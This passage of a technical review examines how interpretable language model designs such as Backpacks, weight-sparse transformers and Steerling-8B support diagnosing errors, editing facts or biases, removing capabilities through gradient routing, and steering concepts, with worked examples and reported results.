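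The inspection worked because the researchers knew what a gender stereotype would look like. A Backpack has about 800,000 sense vectors, and nothing marks the ones that cause errors nobody has thought of.

### Failures predicted from a circuit

Leo Gao and colleagues read a circuit in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and identified errors they had not yet seen the model make. The circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging marks for opening brackets. An attention head in layer 2 computes the average by giving all earlier tokens nearly equal weight, and writes it to channel 1249 of the residual stream. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold. When the average is low, nearly all of this head's attention goes to a "sink", a fixed option that absorbs attention. When the average is high enough, the head attends to the text instead and makes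 two closing brackets more likely.

The weakness is the averaging, which depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose each opening bracket is marked 1 and the model switches to two brackets when the average reaches 0.08.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted | Brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | One |
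| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |

The last two rows show failures that Leo Gao and colleagues predicted and then observed. The model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one when they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before it. It also closed a nested list with only one bracket when they made the list very long. This second failure also occurred in the full model, before pruning, so the search that isolated the circuit can't have caused it.

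This is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to known errors, because the prediction could have been wrong. The errors on long lists closely followed the strength of channel 1249, as the explanation implies. The diagnosis is not quite complete, because the direct test would be to restore the channel to its usual value on a long list and see whether the model then answers correctly.

Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so Leo Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure isn't peculiar to sparse models. The result is weaker evidence that dense models also compute an average, since a model could fail on long lists for other reasons, such as long lists being rare in its training data. They don't report whether stray brackets in comments also mislead dense models, which would have tested the mechanism more specifically.

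Another of their circuits, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, could be used in the same way. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the program assigned its value. A later head uses that name to retrieve the value. If a program assigned the variable twice, two tokens would carry its name, so the model might retrieve the old value. This is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, but a reader can form it before seeing the model fail.

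Finding such circuits still requires knowing which task to examine. Leo Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace either of these circuits without examples of the task.

### Three attributions for one output

Steerling-8B is the only one of the three models large enough for general use. Madsen and colleagues can attribute any passage it writes to words in the prompt, to concepts and to similar training text.

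The attribution to words uses integrated gradients, an existing method that compares each word with a baseline representing its absence. Steerling's baseline is the embedding of the mask token, T_mask. The program moves from the mask to the word's embedding T_i in small steps and averages the gradient of the logit along the way:

score of word i = (T_i − T_mask) · (average gradient of ℓ_y along the path)

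The average matters because the gradient at the word itself can be misleading. Suppose the logit rises by 2 over the first half of the path and then stays flat. The gradient at the word is zero, which suggests the word didn't matter, but the score is 2.

Madsen and colleagues argue that the scores are meaningful because training covered the states along this path, but it covered only the two ends. No training text contained a token halfway between a mask and a word. This makes little difference if the program moves one word at a time, because with enough steps the score equals the effect of masking the word. If it moves all the words together, the untrained states in the middle affect how the program divides the credit among the words. Masking the suspected word and running the model again is a simple check that Steerling's training supports.

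The attribution to concepts adds up each concept's contributions to the logits over all the tokens in a passage. This ranking shows what supported the output, but an error is a choice of one token over another. The difference between a concept's contributions to the wrong and the right token is therefore more informative. Suppose Steerling wrote "English" after the Darrieux prompt:

| Part | Contribution to "English" | Contribution to "French" | Difference |
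|---|---|---|---|
| "Languages" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| "Hollywood films" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "France" | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

"Languages" contributes most to "English", but removing it lowers both logits equally, so the error remains. Removing "Hollywood films", with the residual held fixed, gives logits of 4.5 for "English" and 5.5 for "French", which corrects the answer. The attribution doesn't show why "Hollywood films" was active. If most of the difference between the logits comes from unnamed concepts or the residual, the attribution doesn't name a cause either.

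### Why similar training text is not evidence of influence

The third attribution comes from a search for training text similar to the output, not from Steerling's computation of the answer. Guide Labs built the annotator that labelled the training text on an embedding network called Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The annotator also produced a list of 1,024 numbers for each chunk of text, and the company stored these lists in a searchable index. To search it, the program averages Steerling's internal vectors over the output passage. A small network then converts the average into a list that can be compared with the annotator's, and the program retrieves the chunks with the nearest lists.

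A high rank therefore shows that the annotator represents a chunk as similar to the output, not that the chunk affected Steerling's weights. Madsen and colleagues don't claim influence and describe the method as "similarity not causation". But their formal definition requires comparing the output and the training text using the model's own internal representation, and they say the similarity is meaningful by construction when that representation also feeds into the prediction. The index doesn't meet this condition because another model produced its entries.

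In a test of the search with 1,000 chunks from the index, 96.8 percent appeared among their own ten nearest results. This shows that compressing the index from 4,096 bytes per chunk to 64 did little harm to the search. The test didn't measure how well the translation from Steerling's vectors works, or whether the retrieved text helps explain an output. The retrieved chunks can still be useful leads. If several wrongly called Darrieux an English actress, a researcher could retrain a small model without them and see whether the error disappeared.

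### Diagnosing ordinary models

Researchers can also look for the causes of errors in ordinary models, and recent results are mixed. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features in the 1- and 4-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Classifiers that used the features at the end of the prompt told wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715, where guessing gives 0.5.

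The researchers then looked for features that caused the errors. They excluded features that depended strongly on the option letter, the prompt's format, the order of the answers or the topic. They chose 55 of the remaining features, partly by how each one affected the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They then changed these features one at a time, by setting them to zero or to their average, or by raising them.

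The features predict errors much better than they explain them. Changing features on the question or the answer options corrected 0.189 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058 percent for randomly chosen active features. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny. In the same 41,280 tests, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The effects also didn't keep a consistent direction when the prompt was reworded or the options were reordered.

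Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting errors. Changing HalluSAE's features at the end of the prompt shifted the balance between right and wrong answers about eleven times as much as changing their own features did, but it didn't correct detectably more errors. A large effect on the logits is therefore not enough to diagnose an error.

An attribution graph gives more detail than a single feature. It estimates how much each feature contributed, on one prompt, to later features and to the answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps have measurably different structures. This difference is only a correlate of errors, but the paper also describes a successful correction. A model misread the expression (−(5+(4×9))), and the researchers suspected that it hadn't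 treated the first minus sign as multiplication by −1. They amplified a feature for multiplication, and the model then proceeded correctly. This meets the definition of a diagnosis for one error, in a model that wasn't designed to be readable.

Leo Gao and colleagues argue that such methods have limits. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features can have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, whereas the simplified bracket circuit from their sparse model has 7 nodes and 4 connections. This comparison favours the sparse model partly because it is small and the task is simple. Attribution graphs also don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and researchers usually need a new graph for each prompt.

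These results don't establish that designing a model to be interpretable makes its errors easier to diagnose in general. The Backpack and bracket examples are single cases that the researchers chose, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested errors from eight datasets. Changing one sense vector or one concept might correct just as few of those errors. A fair test would use the same set of errors for an interpretable model and an opaque baseline, and count how many researchers could correct in each without causing new ones.

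### Studies with people

No published study seems to have tested whether an interpretable design helps people find faults in a language model faster or more accurately. The human study by Madsen and colleagues comes closest, but its participants judged whether names fitted lists of words instead of looking for the cause of an error.

Researchers could test whether interpretable models make the cause of an error easier to find by planting a known fault, for example by training an interpretable model and an opaque one on text that contains the same false claim. One group of participants would search the interpretable model for the cause, and another would search the opaque model with the best post-hoc tools. The researchers should score participants on whether changing the component they name corrects the error, and on how long they took to find it. Asking participants whether the explanations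 helped would not be enough, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights shows.

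## Editing a model through its components

Once researchers have traced an error to a component, they can try to correct the model by changing that component. Suppose a model answers "English" to the Darrieux prompt and an editor wants it to answer "French". A good edit has four properties that one can test:

- Efficacy: the model now answers "French" to this prompt.
- Generalisation: it also does so when the question has different wording, or when her language comes up in the middle of a longer text.
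- Locality: its other behaviour stays the same, including its answers about other actresses and other facts about Darrieux.
- Predictability: the editor can work out the effect before running the edited model.

ROME and similar methods for editing ordinary transformers score well on efficacy in standard tests. But the edited models tended to give the new answer even when the prompt ended in "is not", which is a failure of locality. An interpretable design should help most with predictability, because a faithful attribution already shows how much a change will affect the output.

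A weight edit changes the model's stored numbers, so it affects all text the model generates afterward. Steering changes internal variables during generation and leaves the weights alone, so an operator can switch it off or use it for a single request. In simple cases the two are equivalent. For example, halving a stored sense vector has the same effect as halving it each time the model uses it.

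### The effect of changing a sense vector

Suppose an editor adds a vector Δ to sense s of the word x in a Backpack. The transformer that sets the weights doesn't use the sense vectors as input, so for a given text every weight α stays the same. The logit of each token y therefore changes by

change in ℓ_y = A × (W_y·Δ)

where A is the sum of the weights α_sij over all positions j at which x occurs. These weights are never negative, so A isn't either. If W_y·Δ is positive, the edit raises the logit of y or leaves it alone, whatever the rest of the text says.

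For each sense number, the weights over the whole text sum to one, so A can't exceed 1 and the logit can't move by more than W_y·Δ. An editor can calculate this limit for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

In the "river bank" example, suppose the editor adds (−1, 1) to sense 1 of "bank".

| Next token | W_y·Δ | Change if A is 0.2 | Change if A is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
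| "erosion" | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| "loan" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "holiday" | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Before the edit, no choice of weights could make "holiday" more likely than "loan". Some choices now can, because the edited sense scores "holiday" at 4 and "loan" at 3.

The guarantee covers logits and the odds between two tokens, but not a single token's probability. "Loan" can become less likely even though its logit rises, if the logit of "holiday" rises more. The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. If the edit makes the model write a different word, the text that follows changes, and so do the weights. In the Backpack version that allows negative weights, even the sign of the effect depends on the context.

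### Gender, topics and a MacBook from HP

Hewitt and colleagues tried three kinds of edits on their largest Backpack. The first reduced the gender stereotype they had found in sense 10 of many profession nouns. Removing this sense entirely lowered the average ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" to 2.88. When they instead tuned how much of the sense to remove for each profession, using five prompts that weren't in the evaluation, the ratio fell to 2.16. The same kind of tuning had no effect on the transformer they used for comparison.

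The edit generalised to new prompts, although they were all short. Its locality is less clear, because sense 10 of "nurse" favours the word "professional" even more strongly than "She". Removing the sense therefore changes more than the pronouns.

The second experiment steered the model towards a topic, such as sports or music. The program scored every sense vector by how strongly it favoured the topic's name relative to the token it favoured most. While the model wrote, the program multiplied the weights of the highest-scoring senses by up to 3.3, reducing this factor towards 1 as words related to the topic appeared. Hewitt and colleagues compared the method with PPLM, a slower technique that uses gradients to steer an ordinary transformer. They generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics and used a classifier to identify each text's topic. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated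 texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

| Model and steering | Texts on the right topic | Tokens copied from the topic's name | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, none | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strong | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |
| Transformer, none | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, medium PPLM | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, strong PPLM | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |

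At similar levels of control, the Backpack's texts stayed much closer to human writing than PPLM's did. PPLM seems to have succeeded partly by repeating the topic's name. Both methods were only modestly effective, since almost two thirds of the texts still missed the topic under strong steering.

In the third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues changed a fact by removing the part of each "MacBook" sense vector that pointed towards "Apple" and adding a matching amount of "HP". If "Apple" is (1, 0) and "HP" is (0, 1), a sense vector of (3, 1) becomes (0, 4), while (0, 2) stays the same because no part of it points towards "Apple". The edited model continued a sentence about the MacBook with HP's "Linux-based computing strategy". They also replaced the Patriots with the Colts in the senses of "Brady", the American football player.

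They present this as a proof of concept and show a few samples but no success rate. The edit should carry over to any text that contains "MacBook", because the word's sense vectors are the same everywhere. But it works in only one direction. The senses of "HP" are unchanged, so the model should be no more likely to mention the MacBook when someone asks what HP makes.

### Learning from one example

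*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the choice of sense vectors and introduced a task that tests efficacy, generalisation and locality together. The editor gets one simple statement of each wanted or unwanted behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The evaluation uses harder texts, such as a paragraph about Mauritius that leads up to the name of its capital. The edit succeeds if the model gives "Port Louis" a probability of at least 20 percent at that point.

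Other examples concern company chief executives, stereotypes about groups of people, pronouns for professions, recent changes in the world and the grammar of rare verbs. Each has its own threshold. For pronouns, the probabilities of "he" and "she" must be within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

Two further checks measure locality. The first limits how much the edited model's loss on ordinary text may rise, to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent depending on the strictness of the test. Under the strictest limit, a loss of 3 could rise only to 3.00003. The second uses a separate set of texts to test for overgeneralisation. For example, one paragraph describes Kyoto's temples, and the correct name is "Kyoto". A model that had learned to name Tokyo after every mention of Japan would get this wrong.

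Their method, sense fine-tuning, picks about ten sense vectors per example out of the roughly 800,000 in the model. It chooses the senses that get much more weight in the example than in ordinary text, and adjusts only those. In each training step, a sense vector moves by an amount proportional to

α × (W_y − sum over all tokens w of p(w) W_w)

where y is the token the model should have predicted. The vector moves towards the output weights of the right answer and away from the average of what the model currently predicts. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the program chose senses of "aur", a fragment of "Nauru", and training made them favour the pieces of "Yaren". A fragment can also occur in unrelated words, so an edit like this may reach further than the editor intended.

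The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the Backpack's average success rate, which started at 29.6 percent. LoRA is a common method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices.

| Allowed rise in loss | Fine-tuning all weights | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Sense fine-tuning raised the success rate by about 1.5 times as many points as the next-best method under the loosest limit and 16 times as many under the strictest. But under the strictest limit, pronouns and verb grammar account for almost four fifths of the improvement. The success rate for capitals rose only from 9.9 to 12.5 percent, and the rate for recent changes in the world barely changed. Sense fine-tuning also did more damage than the other methods on texts that test for overgeneralisation,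 except under the strictest limit, where it did almost none.

A method designed for ordinary transformers may be better for editing facts. Hewitt and colleagues tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME, on a transformer with 6.9 billion weights and allowed the loss to rise by up to 0.01 percent. MEMIT added 21.0 points for capitals when they marked which words in each example named the subject, but only 2.7 points when they didn't. Sense fine-tuning added 4.3 points to the Backpack under the same limit. The two models are too different to compare directly, but the result shows that an opaque model can be quite editable when the editor specifies exactly what to edit.

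Nobody had to interpret a sense vector for any of these edits, because the program selected the senses by their weights and changed them by gradient descent. The advantage therefore comes from the Backpack's structure, in which each word has its own vectors that add directly to the logits, rather than from understanding what the vectors mean.

### Lending an edit to a larger model

A small Backpack is a weak language model, so the researchers also used its edits to correct GPT-J-6B, a transformer about 35 times larger. They ran the original Backpack, the edited Backpack and GPT-J on the same text and combined their outputs:

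new score = GPT-J's score + β × (edited Backpack's score − original Backpack's score)

The scores are log-probabilities, and β is a number near 1. An edit that makes "Port Louis" more likely in the Backpack also makes it more likely in the combined output. Where the edit has no effect, the two Backpack scores cancel out and GPT-J's prediction is unchanged. The models must share a tokenizer, as these do. Running both Backpacks takes little more computation than running one, because they use the same weights α and differ only in the final sum.

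Under the strictest limit on how much loss could rise, this combination raised GPT-J's average success rate by 4.1 points. LoRA applied to GPT-J added 1.0 point, and fine-tuning all its weights added nothing. The advantage disappeared with looser limits. When loss could rise by 0.01 percent, LoRA added 6.1 points and the Backpack edits added 5.6. At 0.1 percent, both ways of fine-tuning GPT-J did clearly better than the Backpack edits. The combination is therefore useful mainly when an editor can tolerate almost no change in other behaviour. It also leaves GPT-J's computation unchanged, so an edit can help only in contexts where the Backpack applies it.

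### Experts, codes and prototypes

One way to edit Monet is to switch off some of its experts. Park and colleagues did this for subjects such as biology and for programming languages. When they switched off the experts for one programming language, the model became worse mainly at that language. They also switched off experts that the router tended to use more on toxic text, which made the output less toxic with little loss of general performance.

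These edits are less predictable than a change to a sense vector. Switching an expert off removes a known term from its layer's output, but all the later layers receive a different input and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect, so the editor has to run the model to see the result. Selecting experts by correlation can also make an edit less local, since an expert that is active on insults may help the model recognise them as well as produce them.

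Codebook models let an editor force the model to use a chosen code. Tamkin and colleagues steered what their language models wrote about by activating codes associated with a topic. Later layers received these code vectors during training, unlike an arbitrary vector added to an ordinary transformer, but an unusual combination of codes could still be new to them.

Editing a prototype can have little or no effect on a model's output. In PRISM, moving a prototype doesn't change the output if the model then recomputes the residual, so the editor has to hold the residual fixed or change the final vector itself. The channels of the Prototype Transformer have no such residual, but disrupting its "female" prototype still had only a small average effect on the word "women".

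### Edits to fuzzy-logic units

Oskin tested whether units that are clearly on or off are better places for a weight edit. Each edit added a token's direction to a unit's output weights, so that the unit would promote that token whenever it was active. Oskin scaled the edits to have equal effects where the units were active, then measured how much the predictions changed where the units were inactive.

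| Layers | How much less the edits spread than in an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.4 times |
| 4 to 6 | 2.9 times |
| 7 to 9 | 184 times |
| 10 to 12 | 52 times |

The advantage in the later layers is large, but it depends on how one defines locality. When Oskin measured the change over all positions, including those where the edited unit was active, the two models differed by a factor of only 1.4. Edits to the fuzzy-logic model change the output about as much in total as edits to the other model, but they concentrate the change at positions where the unit is active.

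Edits were more local when the unit was rarely active and its value was close to 0 or 1. Whether someone could name the unit from the words it promotes didn't help to predict this, and edits to units with nameable outputs were in fact somewhat less local. As with sense fine-tuning, the component's structure made it easy to edit, whether or not a person could say what it meant.

Even a clean unit may be only one of many that carry a concept. In Oskin's standard model, changing a concept typically required editing a group of 562 units. The training penalty that stops units from being active together reduced this to a single unit, and edits then had much smaller side effects.

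Oskin also installed a new detector for texts that mention both a king and France. The detector is an "and" unit with one input set to respond to "king" and the other to "France". On new texts, it reached 0.35 when both were present and stayed at exactly 0 otherwise. Oskin argues that a conventional neuron can't do this because it adds its inputs. That seems too strong, because if each input is either 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is also positive only when both are present. The fuzzy-logic unit makes such an edit easier to write and read, but Oskin tested only the detector, not whether the edit changed the model's text.

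The last experiment shows why efficacy needs a careful definition. Adding the embedding of "France" to a layer's output made the model more likely to write the word "France", but made its other predictions very different from those for a text that really mentioned France. Oskin then instead added the average difference between the layer's vectors in texts with and without the concept. This made words such as "Paris" and "French" more likely and moved the predictions a little less than halfway toward those for a real mention. All of these results come from models with 125 million weights and one training run per design.

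### Reserving a place for a capability

The edits so far depend on finding the right component after training. Cloud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing the place beforehand. During training, the program multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In a simple version, for a weight θ and a training text n,

θ ← θ − η × m_n(θ) × (gradient of the loss on text n)

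where η is the step size and m_n(θ) is 1 if text n may change this weight and 0 if it may not. Suppose a layer has 1,000 ordinary neurons and 50 reserved for virology. On texts labelled as virology, the mask is 0 for the ordinary neurons, so only the 50 reserved ones learn from them. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons, and the knowledge should go with them.

This could work even when some virology texts are unlabeled. If the reserved neurons already help to predict such a text, the loss on it is low, so the gradient does little to make the ordinary neurons learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues found that routing only part of the relevant data could still confine a capability. Filtering virology out of the training data doesn't offer this protection, because the model can store what it learns from any missed text in any of its weights.

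Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They removed one language from a small bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method balanced removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest better than data filtering did. The removal was also fairly hard to undo. Restoring the original performance by further training on the removed subject took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

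Gradient routing makes a model's parts easier to remove but not easier to interpret. A developer knows where the model's knowledge of virology is stored but not how the 50 neurons represent it. Developers must also decide before training what to remove, so the method can't correct an error that nobody expected.

### Steering Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B has a learned vector for each of its 33,732 named concepts, so it might seem that anyone could steer it by turning one up. The concept module has the same difficulty as PRISM, however, because its residual makes up for any change to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues therefore change the hidden vector before it reaches the module. They scale the concept's vector K_c to length 1, giving a direction e_c, and at every masked position add

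γ × e_c

to the hidden vector, in every layer from a chosen one onward. A positive γ promotes the concept, and a negative one suppresses it. The method works for unnamed concepts too, and it leaves the weights alone.

The same γ would affect some concepts far more than others, because their vectors differ in how closely they match the output weights. Madsen and colleagues correct for this by setting

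γ = τ / (largest value of e_c·W_y over all tokens y)

where τ is the same for every concept. If τ is 4, a direction whose largest effect is 0.5 gets a γ of 8, and one whose largest effect is 2 gets a γ of 2. This equalises the direct effect of adding the vector once. The program adds it again in every later layer, and those layers also react to it, so τ doesn't predict the final change in the logits.

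Suppression has a further complication. A concept's vector raises some logits and lowers others, so subtracting it promotes the tokens it used to lower. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They added a step that directly lowers the logits of tokens the concept favours and leaves all other logits alone:

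ℓ_y → ℓ_y − s × ReLU(e_c·W_y)

where s sets the strength. If the concept scores "journal" at 3 and "problem" at −2, then with s at 1 this step lowers "journal" by 3 and doesn't affect "problem".

Ordinary transformers can also be steered without prompts, by adding vectors to their hidden states. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that does this, although they say that steering without prompts is "not possible in other existing models". Steerling differs in that it already has such a vector among its weights, while other methods estimate one from a finished model's activations.

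Having a vector for every concept did not make steering reliable. After the main stage of training, steering scored 1.020, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.156. The score is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any of the measures it combines is low. Steering never worked for about a third of the rare concepts.

The way Steerling learns its concept vectors suggests a reason. The concept loss trains the network that detects a concept, but not the vector K_c that the module adds when the concept is detected. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unnamed concepts. Only the text-prediction loss can train K_c, and only when the module is using that concept. The vector for a rare concept therefore gets very few updates and may stay close to its random starting value. The formula for γ can make this hard to notice, because even a random direction favours one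 token most, and the calibration gives that token the same boost that a well-trained vector gives the right token.

Another problem may be that steering also adds the vector K_c in earlier layers, although Steerling learns it after the last layer, where it contributes directly to the logits. Oskin's experiment with "France" suggests that the direction that promotes a word at the output can poorly represent the concept inside the network.

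An editor could predict many of the failures by listing the tokens that each concept's vector makes more likely. If the top tokens have nothing to do with the concept's name, steering with it is unlikely to work. Training on more text about rare concepts would update their vectors more often. Guide Labs trained Steerling on another 150 billion tokens in a second stage, called mid-training, with extra code and mathematics, but this text would improve a rare concept's vector only if it included the concept.
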